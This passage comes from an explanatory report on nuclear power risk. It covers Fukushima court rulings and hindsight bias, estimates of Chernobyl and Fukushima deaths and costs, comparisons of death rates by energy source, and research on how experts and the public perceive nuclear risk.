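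Evacuees have also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The majority thought an order would probably not have prevented the accident. The 2008 calculation had put the water in front of the first four reactors at 9.3 metres, lower than the ground there, and the highest water at the southern end. A wall based on that calculation might have left the front open, and the real wave came over the front as well.

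Lower courts have followed that ruling. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the wave, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. The Supreme Court made that judgment and seven others final in January 2026, according to the science ministry's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). On 28 October 2026 the Tokyo District Court again dismissed a claim against the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents a total of about 63 million yen, about 300,000 yen each, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for such damage whether or not it was at fault, so awards like this don't settle whether TEPCO misjudged the warning.

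### Judging a warning after the accident

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some groups were each told a different ending, and another group was told none. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as having been more likely than people who were told none did.

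In 1995 the lawyers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a situation closer to the Fukushima cases. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a winter flood, and about a quarter thought the risk justified it. A second group received the same evidence about the risk, but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed. More than half of that group judged the city negligent.

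Readers can easily make the same mistake with the 15.7-metre figure, because the water did rise to about that height on parts of the site. But the calculation assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the actual one was magnitude 9.0, which releases roughly 16 times as much energy. Nobody in 2008 could have known that this figure, out of all the worrying ones, would turn out to be nearly right.

Other warnings were not followed by disaster. Government seismologists estimated an 87 per cent chance of a great earthquake within 30 years in the region of the Hamaoka plant, south-west of Tokyo. The plant's reactors kept running until May 2011, when the prime minister asked the owner to stop them, and the earthquake had not happened by then. The comparison isn't exact, because the owner had designed the plant for that earthquake. Measuring fairly how often such warnings prove right would require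 a list of all of them, but official inquiries start from an accident and look back at the warnings that came before it.

About two and three-quarter years passed between the meeting with Muto and the tsunami. If an earthquake off Fukushima was expected once in 500 years, the chance of one in that time was about 1 in 180. Even a company that fully believed the 2002 assessment would nearly always have come to no harm by waiting. If 100 plants had each run the same risk, there would have been a 42 per cent chance of a disaster at one or more of them. The fact that other plants put off precautions and came to no harm is therefore weak evidence that waiting was safe, and one disaster doesn't prove that the odds were worse than TEPCO thought.

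The High Court relied heavily on the fact that nobody felt the wave was imminent, including TEPCO's engineers, the scholars they consulted and the regulator's staff. That is a fair reason not to blame individuals, but it doesn't show that the risk was small, because a danger that comes once in 500 years doesn't feel imminent in any given year.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the Supreme Court's acquittals but added an opinion about TEPCO's delay in reporting its 2008 calculation, a failure that doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the 15.7-metre result. The regulator had told companies to report the results of their safety checks, so in his view TEPCO had a duty to report the calculation promptly. It did so only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months. Kusano reasoned that if the regulator had ordered protection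 against the calculated wave, each reactor would have stayed shut after its next inspection until the work was done, and all of them might have been shut down when the tsunami came. He conceded that it was uncertain whether the regulator, which had let the matter drop in 2002, would have given that order.

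## How much harm have reactor accidents done, and what has the fear of them cost?

Doctors could count the people who died of radiation sickness after Chernobyl, but scientists have to calculate the deaths from later cancers, and their estimates range from 4,000 to more than 200,000. The true number affects whether countries that gave up nuclear power for fear of another accident saved or lost lives by doing so.

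### Deaths that doctors could count

Two workers died of their injuries soon after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. According to *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, in which a very high dose destroys the bone marrow. Of these, 28 died within four months. Another 19 of the 134 had died by 2006, mostly of causes that the committee does not attribute to radiation, such as cardiac arrest and tuberculosis.

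The clearest harm to the public from Chernobyl was thyroid cancer. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it. Between 1991 and 2005, doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia reported 6,848 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Fifteen of these cases had been fatal by 2005. In Belarus, the rate among children under ten rose sharply in the early 1990s and fell again once all the children in that age group had been born after the accident, which is strong evidence that the iodine was responsible. But doctors were also looking harder for the disease, and Levchuk and colleagues, comparing districts across Ukraine, found that radiation explained only part of the differences in thyroid cancer, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's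 *Thyroid Cancer after Chornobyl*.

Japan counts 19,782 deaths from the disaster of March 2011, most of them by drowning in the tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). Ten years after the accident, the UN committee knew of no harm to Fukushima's residents that it could attribute directly to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). Ultrasound screening has found many thyroid cancers in the prefecture, but the committee thinks such sensitive tests pick up cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that a plant worker's fatal lung cancer was work-related, though its compensation rules don't require proof that radiation caused a particular cancer.

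The evacuation killed far more people than that. About 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during it or soon afterwards. Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", which include suicides and deaths from interrupted medical care or the strain of displacement. Some of these people had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation, so the reactor accident did not cause all of these deaths. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed more than five times as many people, has certified fewer than 1,000, so the nuclear evacuation probably accounts for most of Fukushima's total. Evacuees have also had more heart and metabolic disease, which the UN committee attributes to changes in how they live (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2023).

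### Predicting the later cancers

The most familiar estimate for Chernobyl, up to 4,000 eventual deaths, comes from the World Health Organization's *Chernobyl* (2005), which summarizes a review by eight UN bodies and the three worst-affected countries. That figure covers only the 600,000 most exposed people: clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. The same line of research predicted 9,000 deaths among 6 million people, including those in less contaminated areas. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), from the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, gives the agency's prediction of 16,000 deaths by 2065 among 570 million people across Europe, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.

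All these predictions use the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose. If the model is right, the number of cancers depends only on the total dose, not on how many people share it. Analysts therefore add up everyone's dose to get a *collective dose*, in person-sieverts (a sievert is 1,000 mSv), and multiply it by the risk per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection put the public's risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*.

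UNSCEAR estimates that 500 million people in the rest of Europe received about 0.3 mSv each over 20 years, or 130,000 person-sieverts altogether. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 6,500 deaths. The same sum for the other groups gives:

| Group | People | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers | 530,000 | 117 | 61,200 | 3,100 |
| Evacuees | 115,000 | 31 | 3,600 | 200 |
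| Residents of contaminated areas | 6.4 million | 9 | 58,900 | 2,900 |
| Others in Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia | 92 million | 0.7 | 66,100 | 3,300 |
| Rest of Europe | 500 million | 0.3 | 130,000 | 6,500 |
| Total | | | 319,800 | 16,000 |

The match with IARC's 16,000 is partly coincidence, since IARC left out the clean-up workers and counted doses over a longer period. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, used lifetime doses and included the rest of the northern hemisphere. She multiplied 465,000 person-sieverts by 5.7 per cent per sievert and got about 27,000 deaths. TORCH-2016, a critical report, multiplied 400,000 person-sieverts by 10 per cent per sievert and got 40,000 deaths, according to The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath*.

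Much of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent per sievert comes from a disagreement about slow exposure. The main evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses in an instant. Some analysts halve the risk for people who receive the same dose over years, and others don't. The estimate of 4,000 deaths uses the higher risk. It covers 600,000 people who received about 66 mSv each, or 40,000 person-sieverts in all, so 4,000 deaths means 10 per cent per sievert. Even so, the estimate is low because it covers so few people.

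The highest estimate comes from a 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues, who predicted 212,000 to 245,000 cancer deaths in Europe and 19,000 elsewhere. Gronlund's doses would cause that many deaths only if the risk were about 50 per cent per sievert, ten times the usual figure. Gronlund discounts the book because Yablokov and his colleagues relied partly on data that, by their own account, did not follow Western scientific protocols.

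In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model to predict that radiation from Fukushima would cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. By the same model, if the evacuation spared 150,000 people 50 mSv each, which is a generous assumption, it prevented 150,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 375 fatal cancers, far fewer than the deaths that followed it. Officials in March 2011 didn't know how much more radiation would escape, so ordering people out was not necessarily a mistake. Moving frail patients without proper care and keeping people away for years are harder to defend.

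### Do very small doses cause cancer?

About four-fifths of the 16,000 predicted deaths in the table would occur in groups that received, on average, less than 10 mSv over 20 years. About three-fifths would occur among people who received less than 1 mSv, which is under five months of natural background radiation. If such small doses do no harm, most of the predicted deaths would not occur.

UNSCEAR finds reasonable evidence that a quick dose above 100 mSv causes cancer, but no conclusive evidence in adults at much smaller doses. Supporters of the linear model argue that even one particle can damage a cell's DNA, so a smaller dose damages fewer cells but isn't harmless. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) cites recent large studies of nuclear workers that suggest low doses do raise the risk. Because those workers received their doses gradually,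 they are a better guide to the effects of fallout than bomb survivors are, though researchers seldom know how much each worker smoked.

Opponents reply that cells repair damage and may keep up with it when the dose arrives slowly. Some think low doses are harmless or even good for people, but others suspect the standard estimates are too low. The radiation consultant Ian Fairlie says the study of bomb survivors began five years after the explosions and so missed many early deaths. An American study of a million people exposed to low doses might help, but Fairlie notes in nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026) that its researchers have not yet published a combined risk estimate.

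Cancer statistics from Europe can't settle the question. About a fifth of people die of cancer, so among 500 million people there would be 100 million cancer deaths without Chernobyl. Chance alone would change that number by about 9,000 either way, and changes in smoking would change it much more. An extra 6,500 deaths would be undetectable, so the failure to find an increase is no evidence against the linear model.

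A threshold would remove the predicted deaths only if the body coped completely with any dose that arrived slowly enough. A threshold on a person's lifetime total of, say, 10 mSv would not remove them. Europeans receive around 50 mSv from natural sources in 20 years, so nearly everyone would already have passed it, and the fallout would add to their risk.

UNSCEAR declines to predict how many deaths low doses from Chernobyl will cause because it finds the uncertainty unacceptable, although it accepts the linear model as a cautious basis for safety rules. That is defensible for a scientific committee, but anyone comparing nuclear power with coal needs an estimate, and leaving the predicted deaths out amounts to counting them as zero.

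### Deaths per unit of electricity

The most widely used comparison is by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research publisher. It gives deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Air pollution and accidents, at European plants |
| Gas | 2.8 | Air pollution and accidents, at European plants |
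| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents, mainly a Chinese dam failure in 1975 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, including evacuation deaths |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents |

None of the figures includes deaths from climate change. The nuclear figure includes only 433 deaths from Chernobyl and leaves out uranium miners who died of lung cancer. Researchers calculate deaths from coal smoke with a statistical model, much as they calculate cancers from fallout, so it is inconsistent to include nearly all the predicted deaths for coal and hardly any for nuclear power.

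Reactors have generated a little over 100,000 terawatt-hours so far. Counting 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima raises the nuclear figure to about 0.18 deaths per terawatt-hour, and using TORCH-2016's estimate of 40,000 for Chernobyl raises it to about 0.42. Even at the higher figure, coal is nearly 60 times as deadly. Nuclear power would be about as deadly as gas only if Yablokov's total were right. But both 0.18 and 0.42 are several times the figures for wind and solar, so the popular claim that nuclear power is as safe as they are depends on leaving out most of the predicted cancers.

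Coal's death rate also varies with the plant and the number of people downwind. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), published by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives a worst case of 77 deaths per terawatt-hour, for Chinese plants. It assumes that the Chernobyl station would have generated 1,377 terawatt-hours over its reactors' lives. A coal plant producing that much at modern European standards would have killed about 34,000 people, compared with WePlanet's range of 50 to 5,000 deaths from the nuclear accident. If the accident's toll were 40,000 instead, the coal plant would be slightly safer, although at the Chinese rate it would have killed 106,000. This test is unusually harsh on nuclear power because it sets the industry's worst accident against the output of a single station.

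### What avoiding reactors cost

If coal is so much deadlier than nuclear power, a country that burns coal because it fears reactors probably loses lives. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure this loss since Chernobyl. They compared reactor growth in 34 countries before and after 1986 and found that each country added an average of 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Over 38 years, that adds up to 389 fewer reactors across the 34 countries.

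They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 and found that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent when a nuclear plant opened. From this they estimated the drop in fine particles and the resulting gain in life expectancy, and concluded that each new plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying by 389 gives 318 million life-years lost worldwide. This assumes that construction would otherwise have carried on at its earlier pace and that each new reactor would have replaced fossil fuel near a large population.

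The total is probably too high by a factor of two or more, because it mistakenly multiplies 389 reactors by 816,000 life-years per plant, and a plant often has several reactors. With two reactors per plant, the total would be 159 million. The conversion also assumes a lifetime of cleaner air, though many of the missing reactors would have run for only part of that time. The economist Alex Tabarrok accepts the paper's broad conclusion but thinks the index behind the conversion is on the high side (*The Unseen Fallout*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). Makarin and colleagues call the calculation preliminary and warn readers not to take the number literally.

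It is also doubtful that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown. American utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1979 and the Chernobyl accident. Reactors from earlier orders kept opening through the 1980s, so a graph of operating reactors doesn't show the collapse until about a decade later. Tabarrok was surprised that Three Mile Island had so little effect on construction, and this delay is probably much of the reason. Growth in electricity demand had also slowed, and high construction costs discouraged buyers. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), US officials projected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have covered its average use that year.

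Fossil fuel money was a political force alongside fear. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies gave about 40 per cent more in campaign donations, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. Politicians who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often after the accident.

These objections reduce the number of reactors that Chernobyl can be blamed for preventing, but they don't show that those reactors would have done more harm than good. Suppose each would have run for 19 years on average and had accidents at the historical rate of three in 20,551 reactor-years. If every accident killed 40,000 people and shortened each of their lives by 20 years, the expected loss would be about 2,200 life-years per reactor. Halving the estimated saving for a plant gives about 400,000 life-years per reactor. Even if that figure were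 a hundred times too high, the saving would exceed the expected loss, provided that the reactor replaced coal or another dirty fuel. A reactor that replaced wind turbines or unneeded capacity would save almost nobody.

Germany gives a cleaner test because it closed reactors that were already running. After Fukushima, the government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to predict what each plant would have generated without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Makarin and colleagues cite their estimate of the social cost, three to eight billion euros a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The higher of Wheatley and colleagues' figures for the average cost of accidents was $5.5 billion a year worldwide. Germany's 17 reactors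 were about 4 per cent of the fleet, so their share would be about $220 million a year. An accident in such a crowded country might cost much more than average, but it would have to cost more than ten times as much to match the social cost of the closures.

The German estimate depends on what would have happened without the closures. If they led Germany to build wind and solar power sooner, the study overstates their cost. The phase-out also predates Fukushima. Germany had agreed on one about a decade earlier, though the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident.

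Japan shut down all its reactors within about 14 months of the Fukushima accident and bought more fossil fuel. The shutdown was one reason for the sharp drop in world nuclear output that Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* describes. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. They estimated that higher prices led people to use less heating, and that about 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 as a result. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days. Neither estimate includes deaths from the extra air pollution. Imported fuel was also expensive in those years for other reasons, so the shutdown does not explain all of the price increase.

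Japan also had more reason than Germany to stop its reactors. At a rate of 13 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, an estimate that includes the events of March 2011, Japan's remaining 50 reactors would have had about a 6 per cent chance of another accident in a single year. At the rate estimated without those events, the chance would have been about 0.7 per cent. It was sensible to check every plant for neglected tsunami warnings, but not to keep reactors closed for years after they had passed the checks.

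### Land, homes and money

Authorities moved 115,000 people from around Chernobyl in 1986 and another 220,000 later. WHO called relocation a "deeply traumatic experience" and reported that the later moves did little to reduce radiation doses. It judged mental health effects to be the accident's largest public health problem, partly because people lacked accurate information and believed that the radiation would shorten their lives.

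After the Chernobyl accident, three areas of the Soviet Union, covering 150,000 square kilometres and home to more than 5 million people, were officially classed as contaminated. By this measure, 23 per cent of Belarus was contaminated in 1986, and UNSCEAR expects the share to be 10 per cent in 2046. Most of the contaminated land stayed inhabited, but about 3,100 square kilometres were too contaminated to live in. Even in Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, the government restricted sales from almost 10,000 farms, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

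Around Fukushima Daiichi, 309 square kilometres were still closed to residents in December 2025, and few people have returned to the districts that the government cleaned up. TEPCO has to remove about 880 tons of melted fuel and debris. By April 2025 it had removed less than four grams, and it has postponed full-scale removal until 2037 at the earliest.

In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning for Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen, then about $160 billion. Makarin and colleagues give $68 billion for the emergency response and decontamination at Chernobyl. Together these come to about a fifth of a US cent for every kilowatt-hour that reactors have ever generated. Belarus has estimated its own losses over 30 years at $235 billion, which would roughly double that. The cost per kilowatt-hour looks modest, but the people who paid it often hadn't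 used the power. Belarus had no nuclear power station when it spent 22 per cent of its 1991 national budget on the accident.

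## How far do experts and the public differ about nuclear risk, and why?

The claim that people fear reactors too much usually rests on a comparison of public and expert opinion. The best-known comparison, *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), found wide disagreement, but not because the public thought that reactors killed many people every year.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

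The psychologists gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, and asked them to rank the items by the risk of dying from each. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky got 200.

Three of the groups were lay people: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, and 25 members of the Active Club, an organisation for business and professional people. The fourth consisted of 15 people who assessed risks professionally. Some of their rankings, with 1 as the riskiest, were:

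| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The Active Club put nuclear power only eighth, so even in 1979 there was no single public view for the experts to disagree with.

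The psychologists found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed those deaths closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. The experts apparently took "risky" to mean "kills many people a year".

To test whether lay people had the wrong death tolls in mind, the psychologists asked League members and students to estimate them. For an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 items, typically 20 to 30 deaths, below the technical estimate of about 100. When asked how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year, they said a few times for most items but about 100 times for nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40 per cent of participants expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in such a year, and over 25 per cent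 expected 100,000 or more.

The psychologists contrasted these answers with the Reactor Safety Study, in which the worst accident would kill 3,300 people promptly. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the figure leaves out later cancer deaths, which the same study put at about 1,500 a year for decades. A total above 10,000 was therefore consistent with the official calculation, though 100,000 in one year was not. Participants also answered on the assumption that the disaster happened, so their answers don't measure how likely they thought it was.

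The League members and students who ranked reactors as riskier than cars can hardly have been ranking hazards by average deaths. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. For nuclear power to kill as many on average, a disaster with 100,000 deaths would have to happen every two years, and no American reactor accident had yet killed a member of the public. Both groups must have given extra weight to a possible catastrophe. The Dutch limit on societal risk also gives extra weight to large accidents.

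### Dread and unfamiliarity

All four groups also rated each item on the nine characteristics from Fischhoff's 1978 study, including voluntariness, control and dread. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. People rated X-rays and ordinary electric power as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

For League members and students, four ratings together predicted an item's risk score almost perfectly: its deaths in an average year, how many times higher that number would be in a disastrous year, how much people dreaded it, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The experts rated the nine characteristics much as everyone else did, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of them. They agreed that a reactor accident would be catastrophic and hard to control, but they didn't count this as part of the risk.

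Many of the characteristics go together. For instance, risks that people run voluntarily tend to be ones they understand and can control. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method, finds such clusters and replaces each with a single dimension. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic used it to plot 81 hazards on two axes, *dread* and *unfamiliarity*. Hazards score high on dread if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. They score high on unfamiliarity if people see them as new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Bicycles scored low on both, while reactor accidents were at the high end of the dread axis. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas unfamiliarity mattered much less.

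A map like this describes people's fears better than it explains them. The same people rated both dread and risk, so a general dislike of nuclear power could have raised both ratings. The map also plots group averages, which hide differences between individuals and make the pattern look more regular than it is in any one person.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study by Fischhoff and his colleagues, surveying 75 Americans online in August 2013 about the same 30 items. The order of riskiness had changed little, and nuclear power came second to handguns. The nine characteristics again reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear power had been an outlier on both in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only 10th out of 30 on unfamiliarity. Participants still rated it the most dreaded item, as well as the most involuntary, the least controllable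 and the most likely to be fatal if something went wrong.

The 2013 participants didn't ask for the biggest safety improvements in the hazards they thought riskiest. They said nuclear power would have to be about two and a half times safer to be acceptable and motor vehicles roughly five to eight times safer, but handguns, which they rated riskiest of all, could stay about as they were. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither sample was large enough for more than a rough comparison with 1978, and that theirs had a larger share of Democrats than the country as a whole.

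### Radiation that worries the experts more

Surveys consistently find that people see high risks in nuclear power and nuclear waste but much lower risks in medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses (Slovic, 2012, *The perception gap*). Most radiation experts consider nuclear power and waste less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon more risky.

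The experts have good reason to worry about radon. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Medical X-rays can also give large doses. A CT scan of the abdomen gives roughly 10 mSv, ten times what an American nuclear plant is allowed to give a member of the public in a year. A given dose does the same damage whether it comes from a hospital or a power station.

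Slovic thinks that people accept X-rays because they trust the doctors who use them and can see the benefit. He adds that differences in knowledge don't explain the gap between experts and the public in any simple way. Part of the gap may also arise because patients judge their own risk while experts judge the total for the population, in which case both could be right. At 5 per cent per sievert, a 10 mSv scan carries about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, which a patient with a serious symptom may sensibly ignore. An expert who adds up millions of scans would estimate thousands of deaths.

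### Choosing power sources without their names

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues tried to measure how much the fear of nuclear power exceeds what its death toll would justify. They asked 1,226 Americans to design a US electricity supply for 2050 that would meet all demand and halve carbon dioxide emissions, using wind, solar, nuclear, gas, and coal with or without carbon capture. Half the participants saw the names of the sources and figures for their risks, and the other half saw only the figures. According to Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, both groups learned how many people had died in the worst accident with each technology.

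People who saw the technologies' names gave nuclear power a share 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who did not. Abdulla and colleagues concluded that dread leads people to choose 40 per cent less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, the choices people made without seeing the names would have nuclear power supply over 25 per cent of American electricity, which would take about 40 more large reactors.

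The 40 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the others, since taking 6.6 points off a share of 25 per cent or more reduces it by only about a quarter. The 6.6-point reduction and the 25 per cent share also imply that people who saw the word "nuclear" were far from rejecting the technology, because they still chose a share of a little under a fifth, roughly what reactors supply today.

Dread of reactors may also account for only part of the 6.6 points. The researchers hid all the names, and the shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so people who simply like solar panels would have chosen less nuclear power once they could see which option was solar. The death figures don't cover abandoned towns, nuclear waste or the spread of weapons, all of which the word "nuclear" brings to mind. Some participants may also have doubted the figures once they saw which energy source they described. Axios'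 *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) pointed out that the cost of new reactors and competition from cheap gas were bigger obstacles at the time than public fear.

### Feelings, worldviews, trust and news

Slovic and several colleagues have argued that people use their feelings as a shortcut. If something makes them uneasy, they judge its risks to be high and its benefits low without working out either. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two others tested this by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high often lowered their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing new about the risk.

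Bisconti (2026), whose polling firm works for the nuclear industry, reports a similar effect in her *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*. In 2025 she showed people a graph of how reliably American reactors run compared with wind, solar and hydropower. Strong support for nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 per cent, and opposition fell from 28 to 15 per cent. A year later she tried eight written messages, half of them about safety, and strong support rose only from 30 to 33 per cent. She suspects that mentioning safety reminds people of danger. But she asked for their opinions again in the same survey, when they could easily guess what the graph was for, so the effect may not last.

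Fear of nuclear weapons may add to public unease about nuclear power. IPUR's *Nuclear power* (2026), from a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, notes that people sometimes associate power stations with nuclear war. It also cites surveys in which people call a nuclear accident "likely", and treats this as an overestimate. Whether it is one depends on how many reactors and years the question covers. For one reactor in one year, it would be a huge overestimate. But at the historical rate of three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the world within ten years is about 45 per cent.

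Other researchers look to people's politics and values. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people choose which dangers to worry about according to the kind of society they want. On this view, people who distrust big companies and want more equality tend to fear industrial hazards, while those who admire enterprise tend to dismiss them. In 2011 the law professor Dan Kahan and two colleagues showed people a fictional scientist, who in some versions thought nuclear waste disposal was safe and in others thought it was dangerous. People were more likely to call him an expert if his opinion fitted their worldview. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research that offers advice on promoting nuclear power, concludes that Americans' opinions on it mostly reflect party, ideology and culture.

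That conclusion seems too strong for the United States in 2026. According to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), Republicans were 10 points more likely than Democrats to want more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with party gaps of 59 points on wind and 49 on solar. The gap between men and women on nuclear power is much larger. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 74 per cent of men but only 44 per cent of women favoured more nuclear plants, and men were more favourable than women in both parties.

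Worldview may still explain some of the difference between men and women. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white American men rated the risks from a wide range of hazards lower than everyone else, and that about 30 per cent of these men accounted for most of the gap. That group was better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and trusted institutions and the authorities more.

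Trust in the people who manage a hazard helps to explain why people react so differently to X-rays and reactors. In an experiment described by Slovic (1993), students rated how news items would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it, so a plant can lose its neighbours' trust quickly but will take a long time to regain it. Evans's dissertation *Nuclear Reactions* (2011) gives the example of the Braidwood plant in Illinois, where traces of tritium leaked into the groundwater. Some residents refused to drink the water even though the Environmental Protection Agency said they were not at risk. The plant's owner had waited years before telling its neighbours about the leaks, which gave them a reason to doubt the reassurances that was unrelated to tritium's danger.

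People who live near reactors often like them better than the general public does. In Bisconti's 2022 survey of plant neighbours, 78 per cent would have accepted another reactor on the site. Familiarity and trust could explain this, but so could the jobs and tax money a plant brings. The most worried people may also have moved away or never moved there.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a broader theory of why the public reacts strongly to some risks that experts call minor. They argued that news reports, official statements and campaign groups can magnify or play down an accident's importance. The public reaction then leads to further consequences, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new regulation, which may cost far more than the accident did. Slovic made a similar point in 1987 about Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths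 but harmed the nuclear industry worldwide. He thought people treated the accident as a signal that experts didn't fully understand the technology.

Some evidence suggests that the news distorts people's idea of what kills them. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often people died from each of 41 causes. Both groups overestimated dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then found the same bias towards dramatic deaths in the coverage of two American newspapers.

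News coverage explains less about nuclear power, though. League members and students thought reactors killed very few people in a normal year, so the news had not led them to overestimate that number. It may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. But a nuclear disaster on television doesn't always change American opinion much. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, more people favoured than opposed nuclear energy from 2004 to 2015, a period that includes the Fukushima accident. Gallup has found a majority against it only once, in 2016, when gas was cheap and there had been no recent accident.

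### How expert were the experts?

The claim that experts judge risk by counting deaths rests largely on the 15 people in the 1979 study. They came from several professions, including law, geography and economics, and nobody could be an expert on all 30 items. In 2002 the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized other researchers for turning this result into a general law about experts. He reported that nuclear waste specialists' opinions depended on much the same considerations as the public's, although the specialists rated the risks lower.

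Evans noted that researchers had never settled what "expert" meant. She compared nuclear specialists, traffic safety specialists, general risk assessors and lay people, who read messages expressing either fear or anger about nuclear energy or traffic accidents. Experts generally rated the risks lower than lay people did, but the groups of experts differed from one another. The messages influenced the experts too, and across all participants, those who read a fearful message judged risks higher than those who read an angry one.

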